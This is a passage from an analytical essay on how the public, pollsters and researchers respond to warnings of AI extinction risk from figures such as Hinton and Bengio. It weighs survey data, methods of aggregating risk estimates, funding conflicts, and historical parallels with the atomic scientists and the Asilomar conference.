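Five of the six differences are in the direction opposite to what the critics claimed. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, which just misses statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. It looks significant without the correction, but the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold about three or four would pass by chance even if no headline had any effect. The drop didn't appear again in the larger experiment a month later.

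The headlines made people slightly more concerned about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last. Participants in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely than an existential catastrophe, and they rated the two about equal in impact.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which a reader who hears about extinction stops caring about bias. They can't show the effect of years of such headlines, because participants answered soon after reading five items. They also can't settle the claim that matters most to the critics, that attention to one subject can leave less for another even if nobody's opinions change. A participant can rate both kinds of harm a 9, but a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary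 committee has a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The evidence for the critics' fears is mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute and the 2026 edition of Bengio's safety report both dropped bias as a topic, which looks like what the critics feared, though there were other reasons for each decision. But Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047. Some legislators had evidently heard the critics, since the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said that they mustn't distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

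### What people tell pollsters

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023 and 50% in June 2025. Concern rose in the months when Hinton and Bengio began to speak out, but millions of people also first used a chatbot in that period, and the poll can't separate the two effects. If the warnings did contribute, their effect had levelled off by 2025, even though both men kept giving them.

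Pew's question doesn't mention extinction. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023 came closer, and 61% of Americans agreed that AI could threaten humanity's future. But the word "could" covers a wide range of views, from people who put the chance at 1% to people who think it's likely.

Support for regulation is high even when the poll question mentions a drawback, which makes the answers more informative. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. But the question combined the two, so people who only wanted companies to protect their personal data would also choose that answer. The result isn't evidence that 80% support the licences or bans that Hinton and Bengio have asked for.

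Small changes in wording can greatly affect poll results. In a 2023 survey, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that people were more concerned about sentient AI than about AI in general. A pollster who asks about machines with feelings will therefore find more concern than one who asks about software. Neither question measures what people think of Bengio's argument, which doesn't require a machine to feel anything.

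Ghaffary describes "persistent public pessimism about AI" in 2026, particularly in the United States. Gallup and Microsoft found in a survey that people elsewhere were more optimistic than Americans.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

The available studies don't isolate the effect of the speaker's name on how people respond to a warning. A good test would show everyone the same warning but attribute it at random to Hinton, an unknown researcher or a company executive. Any difference in opinion between the groups would then be due to the attribution.

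*AI x risk in the news*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports surveys of people before and after they read or watched a single news item. Items from CNBC, CNN and Time seemed more effective at making people think of AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Those items featured well-known individuals or university professors, but more than 80% of participants also trusted the outlets to some degree, compared with about 58% for Fox News. Because the person, outlet and content all differed between items, the surveys can't show which mattered.

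Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They found little strong evidence that warnings from authority figures had raised public interest. They argue that talk of extinction, the best-known message, hasn't led people to take lasting action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the story relates to them. Tests with 1,063 respondents supported messages about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. The researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public, so they have a reason to care about which messages work.

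By 11 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his posts on X warning of extinction had more than 100 million views, according to Ghaffary. Bernie Sanders and the singer Sheryl Crow responded. The Republican Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress, and the Democrat Greg Casar declared an emergency.

The view counts don't establish that Coxon, a little-known employee, reached more people than two of the most famous scientists in the field. Somebody who read several of Coxon's posts is counted several times. News of Hinton's departure in 2023 reached people largely through newspapers and television, for which there is no comparable total. The signature counts on the joint letters aren't comparable either, because signing a letter takes more effort than viewing a post and far fewer people did it.

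Coxon also had better timing. His posts came weeks after the public learned about the Hugging Face break-in. Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him up. Like Hinton in 2023, he had quit a job, which gave reporters an event to cover.

The attention then helped the laureates, because Coxon had made the subject urgent and journalists and politicians turned to people they already knew. AFP interviewed Bengio the following week, and its report, carried by The Times of Israel, introduced his warning by mentioning the recent resignations. Sanders cited Coxon when he invited members of Congress to hear Hinton, and CBS broadcast its interview with Hinton before the end of the month.

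### Who pays for the coverage?

On 24 November 2026 CBS News published Shaun Raviv's interview with Bengio. According to a note beside his name, Raviv is a Tarbell Fellow, funded by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that supports news coverage of AI and places reporters in newsrooms. Its donors have included Open Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety research.

Critics worry that people who fear AI can use such grants to pay for coverage that spreads the fear. Freethink similarly complains that two communities have shaped the debate about AI risk and that the media rarely say so. One is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has made AI risk a priority. The other is the rationalist community, an online movement with many of the same members. Donors can influence coverage without dictating what reporters write. Paying for a reporter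 who covers only AI will produce more stories about AI, and choosing reporters who find the risks interesting will affect which stories they propose.

Defenders of such fellowships usually say that the newsroom's own editors assign and check the work, that donors have no say in it, and that many newsrooms couldn't otherwise afford a specialist. Disclosure also lets readers judge for themselves. CBS disclosed the money where readers would see it, but they can't tell from "a nonprofit devoted to supporting news coverage" who funds the nonprofit, which they would need to know.

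In this case the money probably made little difference to whether CBS covered the subject, because the network had been interviewing Hinton about it since March 2023. Outside money also doesn't always come from people who are worried about AI. GZERO Media's *Yoshua Bengio: AI is moving faster than our ability to govern it*, an interview from July 2026, was a partnership with Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. In it, Bengio warned that AI was developing faster than the institutions meant to oversee it. Gebru and her co-authors might say that such a warning suits Microsoft. But companies also influence coverage without paying for it, because reporters use them as sources.

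## Does having built the technology make someone an authority on its risks?

Building deep learning made Hinton, Bengio and LeCun authorities on how neural networks learn. Judging the risk of extinction also requires predicting how capable AI will become and how companies and governments will react. Their record of predicting capabilities is mixed, and none of them trained in the study of institutions. Their work is a reason to listen to them, but it can't settle the argument, since they know the same technology and have reached opposite conclusions about its risks.

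### What the pioneers know

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), use the term "contributory expertise" for the ability to do the work of a field. One of their examples is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where good advice required knowledge of both radiation and sheep. After radioactive rain from Chernobyl fell there in 1986, government scientists expected the contamination to fade within weeks. They had relied on results from clay soils, but plants in the peaty hills kept taking up the caesium, and some restrictions on sheep lasted until 2012. When the scientists penned sheep in to test a remedy, farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the trials.

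All three laureates have the expertise to do original research on training neural networks. That expertise bears directly on Hinton's point that digital copies of a model can share what they learn, and on Bengio's point that a reward is only a stand-in for what people want. But nobody can tell from a large model's weights exactly what it will do, and the people with the most experience of the newest models work at the companies that develop them, where Hinton and Bengio do not work.

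Nobody has contributory expertise in building superintelligence, because nobody has built it. The people to ask whether a government would notice a danger in time, or whether a power company could recover from an attack, are those who run or study such institutions.

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a field without working in it. Collins and Evans call this "interactional expertise", the ability to discuss a subject competently with its practitioners. Collins acquired it in gravitational-wave physics, and when physicists compared his written answers with a specialist's, most couldn't tell which were his. Bengio has probably gained some of this expertise in policy by leading official assessments for three years. Similarly, a critic who has never trained a large model may still understand the argument.

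AI safety also has its own experts. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes a community held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, with ideas from effective altruism at its core. Its members' moral convictions are hard to separate from their claims to knowledge. Agreement among twenty people in such a community is weaker evidence than agreement among twenty people who reached the same view independently. But the early neural-network researchers were also a close-knit group, and they turned out to be right.

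Many AI experts know little about the study of its risks. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the argument about subgoals behind Bengio's warnings. The least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

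### Radiologists and other predictions

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and ten years have now passed.

Hospitals still want radiologists. Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. American training programmes offered a record number of radiology places in 2025. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

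He has a point about images. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer had 44% less reading to do and found at least as many cancers. But radiologists knew from experience that their job also includes deciding which scan a patient needs, discussing results with other doctors and carrying out procedures. They also knew that a program that works at one hospital may do worse at another with different scanners, and that somebody has to be legally responsible for a missed tumour.

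A medical student who avoided radiology on Hinton's advice would have missed a well-paid career. His forecast was wrong mainly about how a good technical result leads to change in an institution, and most warnings about AI include a similar step. Since he was predicting a success, the mistake doesn't show that he exaggerates danger, but it does show that he can call something obvious and be badly wrong about when it will happen.

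The laureates did much better on their own subject, where their long commitment to neural networks proved right. In 2016 LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning without labels is the cake itself, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and learning from rewards is the cherry. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in a similar way, first on plain text, then on example answers, then on human ratings. But LeCun didn't expect training on text to make such systems as capable as they have become.

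Hinton and Bengio also misjudged the pace of AI progress, as both have admitted. In 2012, ten years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bengio said that a mouse's brain was far more intelligent than any algorithm, though he hedged by adding, "But ask me again in 10 years," according to University Affairs.

Being right about neural networks when most researchers were wrong is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. Many scientists defend an unpopular idea for decades, and those whose ideas fail don't win prizes. All three laureates also backed neural networks, so having been right about them is no reason to believe one laureate over another now.

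People who specialise in forecasting haven't done clearly better. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. "Superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, gave 2.3%. AI reached that standard in 2025. The two groups still disagree. In a pilot study cited in the 2026 safety report that Bengio led, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance of six years of AI progress soon being compressed into two. Superforecasters gave 8%.

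### What other researchers think

Individual pioneers disagree, so it makes sense to ask other researchers in the field too. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

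| | 2023 survey | December 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median chance of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean chance of extinction or similar | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even odds that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even odds that machines can take over every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |

The question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the answers aren't estimates of extinction alone. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean barely rose. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion, or in who replied, can move the median from one round number to the next.

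Survey answers depend heavily on wording. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave respondents different versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for a version about people being unable to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The dates in the table are even stranger, because a machine that can do every task could do every occupation, yet the 2024 respondents put the two 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the full-automation question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which may explain part of the gap.

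The low response rate leaves room for bias. In the 2024 survey, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered a question about extinction put the chance at 10% or more. If everyone who didn't reply thought the danger negligible, that group would be only about 4% of the people invited. Such uniform views among those who didn't reply are very unlikely, for reasons given in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid participants, and hardly anyone dropped out on reaching the questions about risk. Researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else.

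That last result is good evidence that campaigners didn't swamp the survey. It also makes the answers look less like expertise. If people who have barely considered a question answer it in the same way as people who have, their technical knowledge may have little influence on their answers. According to Gizmodo, the researchers behind the 2023 survey warned that such predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

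Other surveys with different questions have produced different results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts frames its questions. Portfolio reports that in a separate survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. That survey had a response rate of 4%. Its result is compatible with the one from AI Impacts, because somebody can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fake news this year.

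In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds so they can improve on their first guesses. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts went through three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a bad cyberattack could cause that without killing anyone.

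The most alarming estimates tend to come from people who chose to speak. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half in an interview series by the campaigning non-profit Palisade Research (described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026), the audience's median estimate was around 50% before anyone had spoken. On the other hand, the AI Impacts survey probably reached too few people at the leading companies, since these now publish less.

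Researchers agree more about the need for safety research than about the odds. In the 2024 survey, 72% wanted more of it. They split almost evenly on the pace of development, with 34% preferring faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers and found that nearly 40% favoured slowing the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll was small, but the share favouring a slowdown had hardly moved even after the summer's break-ins.

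### Averaging Hinton and LeCun

People often want to combine these estimates into a single number, but the result can depend more on the averaging method than on the experts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a second-hand list of individual estimates, with Hinton at 10–20%, Bengio at 20% and LeCun below 0.01%. Using 15% for Hinton and 0.01% for LeCun, the ordinary average of the two is about 7.5%.

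Another common method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Hinton's 15% becomes 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.176, and LeCun's figure becomes about 0.0001. The geometric mean of the two odds, which is the square root of their product, is about 0.0042. That corresponds to a probability of about 0.42%, roughly an eighteenth of the ordinary average.

| Estimates | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
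|---|---|---|
| 15% and 0.01% | 7.5% | 0.42% |
| 15% and 0.0001% | 7.5% | 0.04% |
| 15%, 20% and 0.01% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

The ordinary average is appropriate if either Hinton or LeCun has the correct estimate and each is equally likely to have it. There is then an even chance that the risk is 15%, so the average can't fall below 7.5%, however low LeCun's estimate is. The geometric mean makes more sense if both men are giving rough estimates of the same quantity. It gives extreme confidence a lot of weight. When LeCun's estimate falls by a factor of 100, as in the second row, the result falls by a factor of ten, and if any expert answers zero, the result is zero.

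Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that methods based on odds combined forecasts about world politics more accurately than plain averages did. They could check the forecasts against what happened, which nobody can do for forecasts of extinction.

The claim that experts put the risk at 7.5% depends partly on how that figure was calculated. A writer who cites the experts should give the spread of answers and the exact question, and say who was asked. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That goes slightly too far, because about three-quarters of the researchers put the chance at 1% or higher.

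Lists of signatories are even weaker evidence, since they leave out everyone who refused to sign. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the "plethora of field-leading experts" behind the one-sentence extinction statement, and concludes that their warnings "should be taken seriously". That conclusion follows, but the signatures don't show that most experts agree with them.

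Even the low average isn't very reassuring. If 0.42% is the risk over 30 years, that is about 1 in 7,000 a year. American regulators aim to keep the risk of severe damage to a nuclear reactor's core, a far smaller disaster, below 1 in 10,000 a year. Either average would justify serious precautions, but the higher one would justify spending far more on them.

### Who gains from the warnings?

Everyone prominent in this argument has something to gain. AI employees hold shares that would lose value if governments stopped development, which gives them a reason to play down the danger, though talk of AI's immense power may also attract investors. Hinton's known investments give him a reason to play down the danger he warns about. He and his two students sold their company to Google for $44 million, and he invested in Cohere in 2021.

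Safety researchers depend on donors who already think the danger is real, and a researcher who concluded that it was negligible might struggle to get another grant. AI Impacts responds that it has little reason to please anyone because money for its surveys has been easy to find, but the money is easy to find because some donors care a great deal about the subject. Bengio writes in his October 2026 letter that LawZero answers to no shareholders and has "a plan to secure billions more", but it will have to convince somebody to provide that money.

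The influence of prestige is harder to trace. Inventors look more important if their technology could end the world than if it sorts photographs, and warnings have kept Hinton and Bengio in demand. But Bengio says that for most of his career, pride in his work pushed him away from such warnings.

A speaker's financial interest matters most when outsiders have to take the speaker's word. Anyone can check an argument about why an agent might avoid being switched off, regardless of who pays the writer, but people outside a company can't check an employee's impression of an unreleased model. According to SMARTmania, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people should be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

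LeCun and Ng go further and say that the warnings help large companies shape the law. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally get the regulation they want. Fixed costs are one way this can happen. A $5 million safety audit costs 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and half for one that takes in $10 million, so the large company may welcome an audit that would ruin a smaller rival.

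Hinton's sincerity doesn't answer this charge. The economist Bruce Yandle noticed that bans on Sunday alcohol sales benefited both the Baptists, who made the moral case for them, and the bootleggers, who gained customers. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023, with worried scientists as the Baptists and chief executives as the bootleggers.

The companies' spending is the best evidence that they don't want the rules Hinton and Bengio propose. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Legislators can also exempt small developers, as California did in SB 53. Even a rule that benefits large firms can be worth having. Certifying a passenger jet costs far more than most start-ups could pay, but few passengers would want to abolish certification.

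The charge is more convincing for milder rules, which companies help write and can easily meet. It also applies to companies' talk of coordination. Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much they need one another's agreement, and that each could stop on its own.

### The atomic scientists

Bengio often compares his position with that of the physicists who built the atomic bomb. They too warned about their own work, starting before the bomb was used. In June 1945 a University of Chicago committee led by James Franck, which included Leo Szilard, urged the US government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. The committee predicted an arms race and warned that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

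The government rejected the advice. Its own scientific panel, which included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, saw no alternative to military use. The panel added that scientists had "no claim to special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" of atomic power. Franck's committee didn't claim such competence either, and its members called themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger". They asked for a hearing because they knew a secret. In AI, the staff of the leading companies are closer to that position than Hinton or Bengio.

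After Hiroshima, everybody knew what the bomb could do, and politicians needed physicists to explain it. The scientists lobbied Congress and helped win a 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control. University Affairs quotes Bengio as saying "we haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima". The break-in at Hugging Face got politicians' attention, but it killed nobody, and people could still disagree about what it meant.

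The physicists had less success with other countries. Oppenheimer helped write the proposal behind the Baruch Plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work, and no country could veto punishment for violations. Bengio recalls the plan in his October letter and blames its failure on a race that neither side would leave first. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto.

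The comparison isn't encouraging for Bengio. In 1946 only one country had the atomic bomb, that country made the offer, and the danger was beyond dispute. An agreement on AI would have to cover several private companies in at least two countries, and a product that millions of people use at work. An expert interviewed for CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks it could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War arms treaties. Bombs need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for, whereas anyone can copy a trained model. But training the largest models takes huge data centres, which are difficult to hide.

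Patient work between scientists achieved more. In 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, beginning a series of meetings that continued for decades. At a 1962 meeting, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that would detect underground nuclear tests without foreign inspectors. Governments didn't use the idea then because the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests, but the talks had helped them understand what they could verify. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the bomb project in 1944 for reasons of conscience, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash organisation. Bengio's talks with Chinese scientists resemble Pugwash more than the Baruch Plan, and their most useful result may also be a method of verification.

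### Asilomar

Biologists once paused some of their own research, as the signatories of the pause letter asked AI labs to do. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues called on scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab, and scientists were not to attempt the most dangerous experiments.

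The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months, close to the six-month pause on AI training that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. It worked because the scientists calling for it ran the experiments and could stop them. Most of the few laboratories involved relied on public grants, so the US National Institutes of Health could make the rules a condition of funding in 1976. Hardly any company had money at stake yet. Hinton and Bengio lack similar control over AI because they neither run frontier models nor fund the people who do.

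Berg and his colleagues could also find out whether they were right. They started with weakened bacteria, watched what happened, and loosened the rules within a few years when the feared diseases didn't appear. The people who built the technology had overestimated its danger, though the mistake did little harm. Sceptics of AI risk can fairly cite this. But learning in small steps works only when people survive the mistakes, and LeCun's comparison with aircraft has the same limit.

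The scientists at Asilomar largely left the public out, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected. It halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of local residents, most of whom had no training in biology. The board spent months questioning experts on both sides, then recommended letting the work go ahead with a few safeguards beyond the federal rules. Because it had time to make the biologists answer each other, it didn't have to decide which of them were the greatest authorities. Most people who hear Hinton and LeCun on the news don't have that opportunity.
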